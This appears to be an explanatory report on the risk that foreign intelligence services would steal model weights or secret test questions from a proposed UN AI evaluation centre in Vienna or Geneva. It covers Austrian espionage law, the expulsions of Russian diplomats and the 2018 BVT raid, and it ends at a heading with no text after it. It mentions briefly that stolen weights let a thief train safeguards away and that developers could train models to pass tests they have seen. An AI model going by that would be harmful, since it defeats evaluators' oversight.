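# Espionage in Vienna and Geneva and the risk to AI evaluations hosted there

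## What is at stake when a neutral capital hosts AI evaluations?

The United Nations has its two European headquarters in Vienna and Geneva. Austria and Switzerland belong to no military alliance, and rival powers have used both cities for decades to negotiate and to house joint organisations, including the agency that checks whether states keep their nuclear promises. In 2026 both governments proposed their cities as hosts for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Austria went further than Switzerland and wants a UN centre in Vienna that could assess AI models. Both cities also have unusually many foreign intelligence officers, and a centre that tests the most capable models might hold secrets that those officers' governments badly want.

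### Terms from espionage and from AI

*Counterintelligence* is the work of detecting, preventing and punishing spying by foreign services. For example, a domestic security service might notice that an embassy employee meets a ministry clerk every second Thursday, find out what the clerk hands over, and help bring the clerk to court. The *host state* is the country where an international organisation or facility is located. Austria is the host state of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Switzerland is the host state of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Such an organisation can employ guards and lock its doors, but it has no police force or criminal courts, so the host state is responsible for much of the counterintelligence around it.

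An intelligence officer under *diplomatic cover* holds an accredited post at an embassy or mission, for instance as second secretary for economic affairs, and also recruits sources. Accreditation brings immunity from prosecution, so a host state that catches such an officer can expel them but cannot try them unless the sending state waives the immunity. An *insider* is a person with authorised access who passes on or misuses what that access gives, such as a systems administrator who copies files from the server she maintains and sells them to a foreign service. Passwords do little to stop her because her job requires her to have them.

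*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it, and can try to train its safeguards away. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so anyone can download them and run the model at home. The leading American companies do not publish the weights of their *frontier models*, the most capable models of the day.

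An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small one. The British government's AI Safety Institute supplied test code and a set of biology questions, and the AI company Anthropic supplied the model, GPT-2. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, placed both parties' material in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that kept each from reading the other's. The run took under two hours. The model and the questions were public, so no secrets were at risk; the parties were rehearsing for a case in which both would be private.

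An AI evaluation involves two kinds of secret that need protecting, the developer's model weights and the evaluator's test questions. The questions need protecting because those about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. Many tests only require sending prompts to the model, but others require *weight access*, the ability to inspect or alter the weights.

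Between states, evaluation becomes part of *verification*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines this as checking whether a claim is true, such as a party's claim to have met a requirement, and gives an international agency as one example of a verifier. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on verification dealt with rules for large training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists, among the claims that can be checked, whether a developer applied specified safety tests and what an evaluation found about a system's capabilities. If one government announces that its newest model cannot help anyone build a pathogen, a rival government will want evidence, and someone both governments trust will have to run the test.

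### Why rivals look for neutral ground

The state that hosts a joint institution has advantages over every other member. It issues the visas, its companies run the power and data lines into the building, its police respond to alarms, and its intelligence service can watch the staff on their way home. China would have reason to distrust a joint laboratory in Virginia, and the United States would have reason to distrust one in Shanghai, even if both hosts meant well. A host outside both camps has the same advantages but less to gain from using them.

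Technical work on AI testing raises the same worry. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, prefers on-site tests because they allow full control over access to the model weights and reduce the risk of data leaks. But it judges them unfeasible for now because, without a global framework, states may see them as an intrusion on their sovereignty, fear espionage, and refuse foreigners entry to sensitive AI infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule against placing AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because physical inspection is much harder where an inspector might learn other secrets.

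A neutral site is one way around the refusal, since no inspector has to enter a rival's country. But the inspector then needs access to the model, or at least a connection to it, at that site.

Neutral hosting has precedents. Vienna houses the IAEA, an autonomous organisation within the UN system whose mandate is to promote the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons (Austrian Parliament, *Was ist die IAEO?*, 2026). It also houses the preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Geneva hosts the ITU, the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, and the particle physics laboratory CERN is on its outskirts. American and Chinese envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024 to compare their approaches to AI (Keaten,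 *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Associated Press, 2024).

Since then the two governments have managed without a neutral host. Presidents Trump and Xi exchanged visits in May and September 2026 and arranged a third meeting for November in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlines bilateral exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release, which is close to the work a neutral centre would do. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So the two states whose models matter most have not asked for a venue in Vienna or Geneva, and the US seems hostile to the kind of body that would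 need one.

That weakens the case for neutral hosting but does not defeat it. Officials who compare methods can take turns as hosts, but a standing body that handles other people's models cannot move every few months, and trust becomes an issue again whenever sensitive material is shared. Trust matters even for the modest channel through which Washington and Beijing plan to report AI incidents to each other. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

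### What the governments have proposed

The recent push began in New York in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatories. In the statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not specify how much access is sufficient. The Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, pointed out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds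 and does not legally require testing, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Austria and Switzerland were not among the first signatories either.

Five weeks later, on 28 October, State Secretary Alexander Pröll offered Vienna as the home for such an institution, a UN AI centre, at an online meeting on the control of frontier models. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* describes the meeting as a gathering of nearly 30 nations. In *Österreich schlägt Wien als Sitz für UN-KI-Zentrum vor*, Schwarz-Goerlich (2026) reported for Reuters that the government proposed Vienna because it is one of the UN's four headquarters and already hosts the IAEA and the CTBTO commission, which deal with sensitive technologies. According to the chancellery's account in 5min.at's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*, the centre could supply technical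 expertise for assessing AI models, for standards and for confidence-building between states. In the same article, the foreign minister supports the proposal partly by citing Vienna's record as a neutral hub for overseeing technology.

The offer still lacks detail. The government has not said how large the centre would be or who would pay for it, as Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna* noted. Officials plan to work out its tasks, structure and funding in 2027 and then present the plan to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The most important open question for the risk of espionage is whether the centre would ever receive a model's weights or only send prompts to models that stay with their developers.

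Geneva hosts more AI diplomacy than Vienna but has a less definite plan for testing. The Global Dialogue held its first session there on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under a General Assembly resolution, it is a forum for all governments and other interested parties to discuss cooperation and share good practice, as the United Nations (2026) announced, and it has no laboratory. The World Summit on the Information Society Forum and the ITU's AI for Good summit took place the same week. *Geneva AI Governance Week*, a notice from the IPU, the world association of parliaments, called the combination the largest concentration of international AI governance activity to date. On 21 and 22 June 2027 the city will host the next in the series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* quotes Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister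 responsible, calling Geneva "the natural home for this work". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, formerly head of CERN, as its delegate, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* from BAKOM, the federal communications office.

In October 2026, Swiss members of parliament presented motions that would have the government work towards minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and support an international network that secures independent evaluation and verification. The government said in November that it was ready to accept them, without giving reasons, and the National Council, the lower house, has yet to vote, according to AWP's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of that house, argued in a column, Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, that AI makers still largely test their own products. He suggested that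 Switzerland could turn its National Test Institute for Cybersecurity into an independent test body for AI, much as its laboratory at Spiez examines chemical and biological agents for the world. States would negotiate the rules in Geneva, but the testing would not have to take place there.

Other proposals concern shared computing. Diplomatic Courier's *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* proposes Switzerland as host for an international research platform, citing its neutrality, stability and experience as a go-between. The International Computing and AI Network (ICAIN), a Swiss initiative, pools computing power, data and researchers from several countries for work on climate, health and similar problems. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes it as decentralised, so it too has no single building to guard. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a spokeswoman for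 Rösti's ministry told Swissinfo that there were no concrete discussions about taking part in or hosting a European "CERN for AI".

Governments can also test models together without a neutral site. The international network of AI safety institutes published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, one on languages and cybersecurity, and one on AI agents, which the United States did not join. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise. But China took part in none of the three, and cooperation among friendly governments is weak evidence about what rivals would accept.

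Another line of work relies on trusted hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware mechanisms that would let a state prove, for instance, that a model reached the required score on a safety evaluation. Their main limit is that they reveal nothing about data centres that lack them.

### What a spy could steal

No account of the Austrian and Swiss plans mentions a facility in Vienna or Geneva that holds the weights of a frontier model today. This isn't proof that none exists, because companies do not publish lists of where they keep copies. But the Vienna centre is only a proposal, and Geneva's new AI events are meetings. The Swiss assets that Andrey lists are a supercomputer in Ticino, across the Alps from Geneva, and an open-source language model, which is already public, so there is no need to steal it. The risk therefore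 concerns what could happen if states build what they are now discussing, and the arrangements can still change.

Both governments use older institutions as models. The comparison Austria uses most, with the IAEA, fails because an AI test centre may hold the thing it inspects. IAEA inspectors travel to nuclear plants, and the uranium stays there. A thief who broke into the agency's headquarters could take valuable information about nuclear programmes but no uranium, whereas one who copied a model's weights from a test centre would have the model itself. The weights fit on a few ordinary drives, and the owner still has the original, so the theft might go unnoticed for a long time. A centre that never received weights would be a less valuable target, but its secret test questions and its reports on how to get past a model's safeguards would still be worth stealing.

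Several things that make a city acceptable to rival states also help their spies. Every major power keeps an embassy and one or more missions to international organisations there, and each accredited post can serve as diplomatic cover. A joint body must recruit from its member states, including rivals, and would lose the impartiality that justified it if it turned away whole nationalities, so rivals have a supply of possible insiders. A small neutral state that earns part of its income from hosting everyone also has reason to avoid quarrels with large states over expelled diplomats. Austrian law has also helped spies in Vienna, because it has long punished spying mainly when it harms Austria itself.

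Espionage in Vienna and Geneva does not make theft certain, and the fair comparison is with the risk AI developers already face at home, where intelligence services also target them. If a rival has already stolen a model's weights in California, it gains nothing by stealing them again in Vienna. But a neutral centre with weight access adds one more copy, in a building whose surroundings the developer's own government does not police. A government deciding whether to allow that copy has to weigh the value of a test result its rival will believe against the chance that the rival's intelligence officers, some of whom already live in the city, will steal the model.

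## Why do so many foreign intelligence officers work from Vienna, and what does Austrian law punish?

Intelligence services do not publish lists of their officers, so every figure for spies in Vienna is an estimate. The most concrete one concerns Russia. In August 2026 the independent Russian outlet Agentstvo used a database of public figures to link at least 20 of the 117 officially listed employees of Russia's missions in Austria to Russian intelligence services, according to The Insider's *Austria to expel four Russian diplomats on suspicion of espionage*. Agentstvo also found likely links for seven of the 22 employees at Russia's mission to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE). The true number could be lower, because a past link does not prove that someone spies today, or higher, because an officer with good cover would not appear in a database.

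People who study espionage in Vienna usually attribute it to the city's history, its location, the number of diplomatic posts, lenient criminal law and a reluctance to expel anyone. An Austrian government can change the law and its approach to expulsions, but it can do little about the other three.

### History, location and the number of posts

Vienna has had a reputation as a nest of spies since the Allied powers divided it into sectors after the Second World War, according to enikos.gr's *Αυστρία* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Paul Schliefsteiner directs ACIPSS, an Austrian research centre for intelligence and propaganda studies. He told the Austria Press Agency (APA), in an interview published in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Spionagegesetz*, that Austria had "a certain role to play" until 1990, partly in the interest of everyone involved. He also cited Vienna's location, close to the Balkans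 and the countries of the former Habsburg monarchy and within reach of the industrial regions of southern Germany and northern Italy. He added that people should not underestimate how pleasant the city is to live in, since spies like to live well too.

History helps explain why foreign intelligence services came to Vienna, but the number of diplomatic posts there better explains why they remain more than three decades after the Cold War. Large states such as Russia and the United States often keep separate ambassadors for Austria, the OSCE and the UN organisations, according to enikos.gr. This gives their services a choice of buildings and job titles that most capitals of Vienna's size do not offer.

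Austria had 8,199 accredited people on 1 March 2025, according to *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium* (2026), a report by Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof Österreich). Of these, 2,627 were diplomats and 3,776 were in the country as relatives of accredited staff. Most have nothing to do with espionage, and the count is a better guide to how much cover is available than to how many officers use it. But if even one in fifty worked for an intelligence service, Austria's small counterintelligence service would have more than 160 people to watch.

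A new AI centre would add accredited posts to this total, because member states would send delegations to it, as they do to the IAEA.

### The aerials on Russian roofs

Embassies can also collect intelligence with equipment. Until 2026, there were so many satellite dishes and antennas on the Russian embassy in the Landstraße district and on Russia's mission in Donaustadt, across the Danube, that the Austrian press called them the *Antennenwald*, or forest of antennas.

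A dish receives radio signals from the direction it points. A communications satellite transmits over a wide area, and anyone there with a suitable dish pointed at it can record the same signal as the intended recipient. Encryption protects the content, though an eavesdropper may still learn when a link is busy. Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”* reports that the journalist Erich Moechel studied high-resolution maps of the Russian roofs and concluded that the antennas pointed precisely at the UN, the OSCE, the IAEA and important communication hubs. Russia was suspected of listening mainly to the international organisations, but also to Austrian authorities.

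The direction of a dish is evidence of what it can receive, but it does not show what the operators recorded. Austrian police cannot enter an embassy to find out. In April 2026 the government asked Russia to lift the suspected operators' immunity so that prosecutors could investigate them. Russia did not do so, and in early May Austria expelled three diplomats whom media reports connected with the eavesdropping. The Russian embassy called the expulsions politically motivated. Russia has since begun to remove equipment. Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger said on 11 November that three installations had been removed, News.at reported.

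Dishes like these would mainly threaten an AI centre's communications. Model weights stored on a drive in a guarded room send out no radio signal for a dish to pick up, but if a centre sent its test questions over a poorly encrypted satellite or radio link, the dishes' operators might be able to read them.

### Caution about expulsions

On 23 October 2026 Austria declared four more Russian diplomats personae non gratae, which required Russia to withdraw them. Three worked at the embassy, and the fourth dealt with military security and arms control at the mission to the OSCE. Meduza's *Austria orders expulsion of four Russian diplomats suspected of spying* (2026) cites a report in the magazine Profil that Austrian authorities had long known about all four and had kept them on internal lists of suspects. An inquiry began only in mid-August, after the news outlet Proekt published its findings.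 The Insider reports that the authorities felt they needed more specific and legally significant information to justify an expulsion.

Austria chose to set a high standard of proof. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets the foreign ministry declare a diplomat unwelcome without giving any reason, as Rechnungshof Österreich points out. One argument for the high standard is that Moscow answers expulsions in kind. Vindobona's *No More "Island of Spies"* reports that after the October round of expulsions, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Dmitry Lyubinsky, announced countermeasures that would be "inevitably painful" for Vienna. A security service may also prefer to watch a known officer than to wait for an unknown replacement. But a foreign service that sees its officers stay on a list of suspects for years will conclude that the risk is small.

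Press reports give several totals for the expulsions, and most of the differences come from the dates at which the counts start and stop. Vindobona counted 14 Russians expelled between the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and May 2026. That figure includes the three from May, so the total before them was 11. Adding the four from October gives 18, which is the number that enikos.gr reported on 23 October. Meinl-Reisinger's figure of eight covers only the period since the present coalition took office in March 2025. The rounds of May and October account for seven of her eight. The remaining one probably left between March 2025 and April 2026, because the longer counts then add up:

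| Period | Russians expelled | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | 10 (by subtraction) | 10 |
| March 2025 to April 2026 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |
| May 2026 | 3 | 14 |
| 23 October 2026 | 4 | 18 |

Vindobona reports that Austria has expelled eighteen Russian diplomats since February 2022, while enikos.gr gives the same number since 2020. Both can be right only if Austria expelled none between those dates, so "eighteen since 2020" is the safer wording.

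Besides expelling diplomats, the government also stops some people before they arrive. Since March 2025 it has refused entry visas in 63 cases under a stricter policy on accrediting diplomats, according to News.at. The number of Russian diplomats accredited in Austria has fallen by 23 percent since 2022, according to Vindobona. Not everyone refused a visa was necessarily a spy, but refusing an intelligence officer entry has advantages over expelling one later, because the officer never gains immunity in Austria or meets a source there. These numbers suggest that Austria has become considerably less reluctant to act against foreign spies under the present government, at least those from Russia.

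### What sections 256 and 319 punish

In practice, Austria can do no more than expel an officer who has diplomatic immunity. Criminal law matters for everyone else involved, such as a clerk who sells documents, a courier, or an officer who poses as a businessman and has no immunity. Two sections of the Austrian Criminal Code deal with them directly.

Section 256 covers a secret intelligence service that works to the detriment of Austria. Its text, in JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*, is a single sentence with four elements:

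- *The offender* can be anyone. Citizenship and profession do not matter.
- *The conduct* is setting up such a service, operating it, or supporting it "in any way". The last option is very broad, and a person who hands over one document can fall under it.
- *The organisation* must be a secret intelligence service. The section does not require it to belong to a foreign state. Austrian law has no definition of espionage either, as Rechnungshof Österreich found, though the three ministries it audited all understand it as obtaining unknown, protected information by intelligence methods.
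- *The effect* must be to the detriment of the Republic of Austria.

The offence carries six months to five years in prison. Its fourth element, harm to Austria, made Vienna comfortable for spies, because an officer who used the city to spy on Germany, the IAEA or Iranian exiles could argue that Austria had not been harmed.

Section 319 doesn't require the prosecutor to show that Austria was harmed. According to JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*, it applies only to people who, inside Austria, set up, operate or support a military intelligence service for a foreign power or for a supranational or intergovernmental body. The maximum sentence is two years. International organisations appear in the section only as possible employers of spies, and it gives them no special protection as victims.

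A prosecutor could use section 319 against a military intelligence service whatever its target, or section 256 if the spying harmed Austria. *Spionagegesetz*, in trend, and many other reports therefore overstate slightly when they say that spying on international organisations has gone unpunished in Austria, though most espionage against a UN body would fit neither section well.

### The reform that failed and the bill of November 2026

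Politicians have long known about the gap. In April 2024, after the arrest of Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer whom a Vienna court has since convicted, Justice Minister Alma Zadić of the Greens announced that she would close it. She wanted prosecutors to be able to act against foreign spies who target international organisations based in Austria or "friendly states", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2024). Interior Minister Gerhard Karner of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) agreed that penalties should rise, and renewed his call for powers to intercept messages on services such as WhatsApp, which the Greens resisted. The ÖVP made the espionage reform conditional on these powers, and the reform failed, according to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* (2026).

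The obstacle disappeared in the summer of 2025, when a new coalition of the ÖVP, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS passed the messenger surveillance law. The justice ministry, now under Anna Sporrer of the SPÖ, had a new espionage draft by 9 March 2026. The coalition parties then discussed it for months, and in August the ministry still hoped to take the next steps in the autumn, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026). Government sources told reporters that the ÖVP had tied this draft, too, to another law, which would give military intelligence more powers. The coalition still has not agreed on the military law, but on 11 November 2026 the cabinet approved the espionage bill without it.

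The bill changes the law in several places:

- Spying to the detriment of Austria would carry up to ten years in prison instead of five.
- A new section 319a would punish spying to the detriment of EU bodies, or of international organisations that have their seat in Austria, with up to five years.
- Recruiting an agent would become an offence, and so would letting oneself be recruited.
- Penalties would rise for covert military intelligence under section 319, and for people who damage property or data or disrupt computer systems on behalf of a foreign service.

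The recruitment offences mainly target what State Secretary Jörg Leichtfried, who is responsible for state security, calls "disposable agents". A foreign service finds them on social media and pays them for a single job, for instance about 100 euros for a drone photograph of a power plant. They often do not know who they are working for.

The bill would also define "detriment" more broadly. According to the passage quoted in FPÖ's *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026), an act would qualify if it could endanger Austria's reputation, security, prosperity or other concrete and significant interests, even if it caused no actual damage. Vindobona explained that under the March draft, the risk of political tension with a partner state would suffice, for instance if someone in Vienna spied on another EU country. The bill would therefore indirectly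 achieve much of what Zadić wanted for friendly states.

Sources disagree on the maximum penalty for spying on organisations based in Austria. Heute's *A bisserl absurd* gives ten years, while the reports in trend and News.at give five, as does the FPÖ's quotation from section 319a. Five years is therefore the better-supported figure.

None of this is law yet. According to APA-OTS's *Rechnungshofbericht* (2026), Leichtfried told parliament's audit committee on 1 December that the bill was still in consultation, the stage at which authorities, associations and citizens comment on a draft. The coalition wants the law to take effect in mid-February 2027.

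### One theft under both versions of the law

Suppose a systems administrator at a UN body in Vienna copies confidential files about a third country and gives them to an intelligence officer who works as second secretary at a foreign embassy. The administrator isn't a diplomat, and the UN body waives any immunity she has as its employee.

Under present law, a prosecutor would look first at section 256. The administrator's conduct fits because she has supported a secret intelligence service, but the files belong to the UN and concern another country. The prosecutor could argue that the theft harms Austria by damaging its standing as a host, but the court might not accept this as a detriment. The prosecutor could also use section 319 if the second secretary works for a military service such as Russia's GRU, and the administrator would then face at most two years in prison. If he works for a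 civilian service and the files have no military content, section 319 probably does not apply. Her punishment could therefore depend on which service employs him, which she may not know.

Under the bill, the new section 319a would apply whichever service the second secretary works for, and the administrator could go to prison for up to five years. The prosecutor would have to show a detriment to the UN body, which is much easier than showing one to Austria. The prosecutor might also try the amended section 256, which has a maximum of ten years, because its new definition includes danger to Austria's reputation and Meinl-Reisinger has said publicly that espionage threatens the country's reputation as a seat of the UN. Agreeing to work for the second secretary could itself be an offence, even if the police caught the administrator before she had copied anything.

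For the second secretary the bill changes little, because he has immunity under both versions.

If the administrator worked at the UN AI centre that Austria has proposed and copied a model's weights, section 319a would protect the centre, because it would be an international organisation with its seat in Austria. A defence lawyer might object that the copying harms the developer and not the centre, which still has its copy. That objection seems weak, because the centre would also lose the trust it needs to receive other models, but no court has decided such a case. Protection would be less certain for evaluations held outside an international organisation. Section 319a would not cover a private company's laboratory in Vienna or a visiting team from a foreign government's AI institute, so prosecutors would have to rely on section 256 and its wider idea of detriment.

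A revised Information Security Act, which parliament's constitutional committee discussed on 26 November, might close part of that gap. It would extend the rules on classified information to companies and research institutions and punish unauthorised disclosure with up to three years in prison, according to ÖVP's *Gerstl* (2026). It would help an AI laboratory only if the material there had been classified.

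The bill may also leave investigators with weaker powers in UN cases than in Austrian ones. The 2025 surveillance bill on the Austrian Parliament's website lets investigators intercept messages to prevent attacks that carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years, and to prevent offences under section 256. Section 319a carries a maximum of five years, so it would meet neither condition unless lawmakers add it. Leichtfried expects the interception technology to be ready at the end of March 2027, and the Constitutional Court has yet to decide whether the power is lawful.

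### The objections

The security expert Martin Kreutner warned that a law against spying on every international organisation in Vienna would lead Austria into diplomatic and political minefields. The government was thinking of Russian eavesdropping, he said on Austrian radio, but "almost every embassy" has antennas on its roof. If he is right, prosecutors who apply the law evenly will eventually catch a friendly government spying, and sparing it would confirm Moscow's complaint that Austria acts for political reasons. According to Heute, Leichtfried replied that it was "a bit absurd" to argue that the state should not react to new forms of crime, and that clear legal rules were better than the present situation. That is a fair defence of having a law, but it does not address spying by friendly governments. Immunity will keep most embassy staff out of court, so the awkward cases will involve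 their local sources.

Prosecutors object that they lack the staff. Anna-Maria Wukovits, vice-president of their association, expects a "massive" amount of extra work that present numbers cannot handle, because espionage cases involve foreign states and take a great deal of time. "We are at the limit," she said, according to trend. In September the union of judges and prosecutors made a similar complaint about the information security bill, writing that the official impact assessment had once again ignored the extra staff that courts and prosecutors would need (GÖD, 2026). Leichtfried answered that clearer offences would make the work less complicated, and Sporrer promised to review staffing. Leichtfried is right about the legal argument, since prosecutors would no longer need to prove harm to Austria in UN cases. But finding evidence would take just as long, and prosecutors would also have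 to handle cases they could not bring before.

The Directorate State Protection and Intelligence (DSN), Austria's domestic intelligence service, is also short of staff. The interior ministry's counterespionage staff roughly doubled between January 2017 and January 2025, but the overtime bill rose to 373 percent of its 2017 level by 2024, according to Rechnungshof Österreich. At the start of 2025 the ministry had not yet fully met the DSN's requests for more people. If the DSN and the prosecutors get no more staff, the new offences may go largely unenforced.

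The right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), which is in opposition, says it wants real spies punished harshly but regards the bill as an attack on free speech. It argues that words like "reputation" and "prosperity" are too vague to meet the constitution's requirements for a criminal statute. It also objects to the ministry's explanatory notes. The extract printed in FPÖ's *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026) mentions disinformation campaigns and says that organised, manipulative spreading of false reports may be punishable under section 256, which the party fears a government could use against journalists and the opposition. The party takes the absence of the words "for a foreign power" from section 319a as proof that the target is people who expose scandals.

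That last inference is weak, because Section 256 does not contain those words today either, and everyone treats it as a law against spies. The complaint about vagueness deserves more attention. NEOS (2026), one of the governing parties, says the reform defines more clearly when Austria suffers a detriment. The bill does replace an undefined word with a list, but the list includes danger to the country's "reputation", which could cover a great many things, including accurate reporting that embarrasses a minister. The requirement of a secret intelligence service should protect ordinary journalism if it stays in the final text and courts read it strictly. The FPÖ's extract from the notes omits several passages, so it may make the notes look broader than they are. An explicit exemption for journalism would answer much of the criticism. The ÖVP says the information security bill has one, which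 protects journalists who receive and publish classified material as long as they did not incite the leak.

Experts who welcome the espionage bill do not expect it to rid Vienna of spies. The historian Thomas Riegler called it more than a milestone for security policy but doubts it will reduce espionage by itself. Schliefsteiner told APA that professional spies already live with the risk of capture and that many have diplomatic protection. He thinks disposable agents may be easier to deter once courts have convicted a few and word has spread. He also expects friendly governments, above all in the EU, to notice the change, because Austria had a reputation, deserved or not, for tolerating spying that wasn't aimed at Austria itself.

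## What happened in the 2018 raid on Austria's intelligence service, and how did allied services respond?

On 28 February 2018, an Austrian police unit for street crime searched the headquarters of the BVT, then the country's domestic intelligence service, and took data that other countries' services had supplied in confidence. Some of those services then stopped sending the BVT sensitive material. The raid gave friendly governments a more pressing reason to distrust Austria than its lenient criminal law did.

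The episode matters to anyone planning an AI centre in Vienna because counterintelligence depends partly on warnings from abroad. If a foreign service learns that an intelligence officer in Vienna is trying to recruit one of the centre's engineers, it will tell Austria only if it expects Austria to keep the warning and its source secret.

### How the search came about

Anti-corruption prosecutors ordered the search, a judge approved it, and the interior ministry supplied the police. Austrian politicians have argued ever since about who was really in charge.

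The most detailed account is *Die Affäre BVT* (2019), which the Social Democrats (SPÖ), then in opposition, wrote at the end of a parliamentary inquiry. It is partisan, and its purpose is to blame Herbert Kickl, the FPÖ interior minister. But it cites files and testimony for most of its details, and court records and transcripts confirm some of them.

By autumn 2017 the press had begun to report on an anonymous dossier about the BVT. The dossier accused senior officials at the BVT and the interior ministry of misusing data, falsifying expenses, embezzling ransom money and committing sexual assaults. Prosecutors opened an investigation in October but made little progress. In December a coalition of the ÖVP and the FPÖ took office. On 19 January 2018 Peter Goldgruber, the ministry's secretary general and Kickl's most senior official, visited the prosecutors and gave them the dossier, which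 contained nothing new to them.

New witnesses did more to advance the case. Goldgruber and Udo Lett, an adviser to Kickl, met current and former BVT employees who had grievances against the service. Kickl attended one of these meetings, apparently only briefly. Three witnesses then testified, each accompanied by Lett. According to the SPÖ, the lead prosecutor, Ursula Schmudermayer, did not learn of the meetings until July. A fourth witness, whom the ministry had not interviewed beforehand, gave testimony that helped the suspects, and the search two days later surprised him.

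One of the three, who worked on the BVT's computers, persuaded the prosecutors to hurry by warning them that someone had probably installed a way to delete data remotely. His colleagues later told the inquiry that no such mechanism existed.

On the afternoon of 27 February, Goldgruber introduced the prosecutors to Colonel Wolfgang Preiszler, who was also a local FPÖ politician. Preiszler was to lead officers of the EGS, a police unit that deals with drugs, violence and theft. They used a Google Maps printout to plan how to get into the building. An EGS officer told the inquiry that Preiszler briefed his people at about 6 p.m. and that nobody gave them a written order, according to a transcript published by the Austrian Parliament. The duty judge approved the searches orally at around 10.30 p.m. He signed the orders the next day, when Schmudermayer stopped at his home on her way back from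 the BVT.

At about nine in the morning, five people rang at the BVT's gate and said they had come from the Vienna criminal police for a meeting. Once inside, Preiszler told the two guards that a search was under way and forbade them to use their phones, cameras or door controls. A guard confirmed in testimony published by the Austrian Parliament that Preiszler and Schmudermayer had come to him in person. About 30 more officers waiting in a stairwell across the street then came in. They carried pistols under their clothes, and most wore protective vests in case someone in the building panicked. In all, 58 EGS officers, five prosecutors and eight computer specialists searched six offices at the BVT and the homes of four employees.

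### What the prosecutors suspected and what the police took

A 2020 decision by Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2020), sets out the allegations against the head of the BVT's intelligence section, whom the parliamentary papers call B.P. Prosecutors suspected him of abusing his office in three ways:

- Between 2014 and September 2015 he allegedly got a colleague to copy or hand over data for which he had no official need.
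- In 2015 he allegedly copied data from a criminal case against the lawyer Gabriel Lansky, or had others copy it, against a court's order.
- In 2016 he allegedly gave South Korean representatives three of 30 blank North Korean passports that the Austrian State Printing House had supplied.

Four other people were suspects, among them the BVT's director, Peter Gridling, whom prosecutors accused only of failing to act. Prosecutors treated the head of the BVT's extremism unit as a witness, not a suspect, but police searched her office and took about 80,000 of her emails. EGS officers leafed through her case files, although they lacked the security clearance to read them.

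Press reports listed the haul as two mobile phones, a desktop computer, three USB sticks, eight floppy disks, 397 pages of correspondence and 315 CDs and DVDs, with an estimated 40,000 gigabytes of data. The list and the estimate don't fit together. An ordinary DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, so 315 of them hold less than 1,500. Either the estimate is far too high or the list leaves out hard disks. It does leave out at least one, a silver hard disk whose contents the SPÖ describes:

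- the BVT's central register of informants, as of 2013
- communications on a system called Neptune from 2013 to 2017, and a Neptune database from 2016
- email archives of the service's communications centre from 2012 to 2015
- backups from the Police Working Group on Terrorism, a European police forum, from 2012 and 2013

Neptune connects the members of the Club de Berne, an informal forum in which the domestic services of EU states (then including Britain), Norway and Switzerland share intelligence. The disk therefore held other countries' secrets as well as the names of people who had secretly helped Austria. According to the SPÖ, the duty judge later told the inquiry that his approval had not covered data about foreign services.

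There is no evidence that anyone passed the contents of the disk to a foreign power. This only partly reassured the partners, because the BVT could no longer tell them who had seen their material.

### What the courts decided

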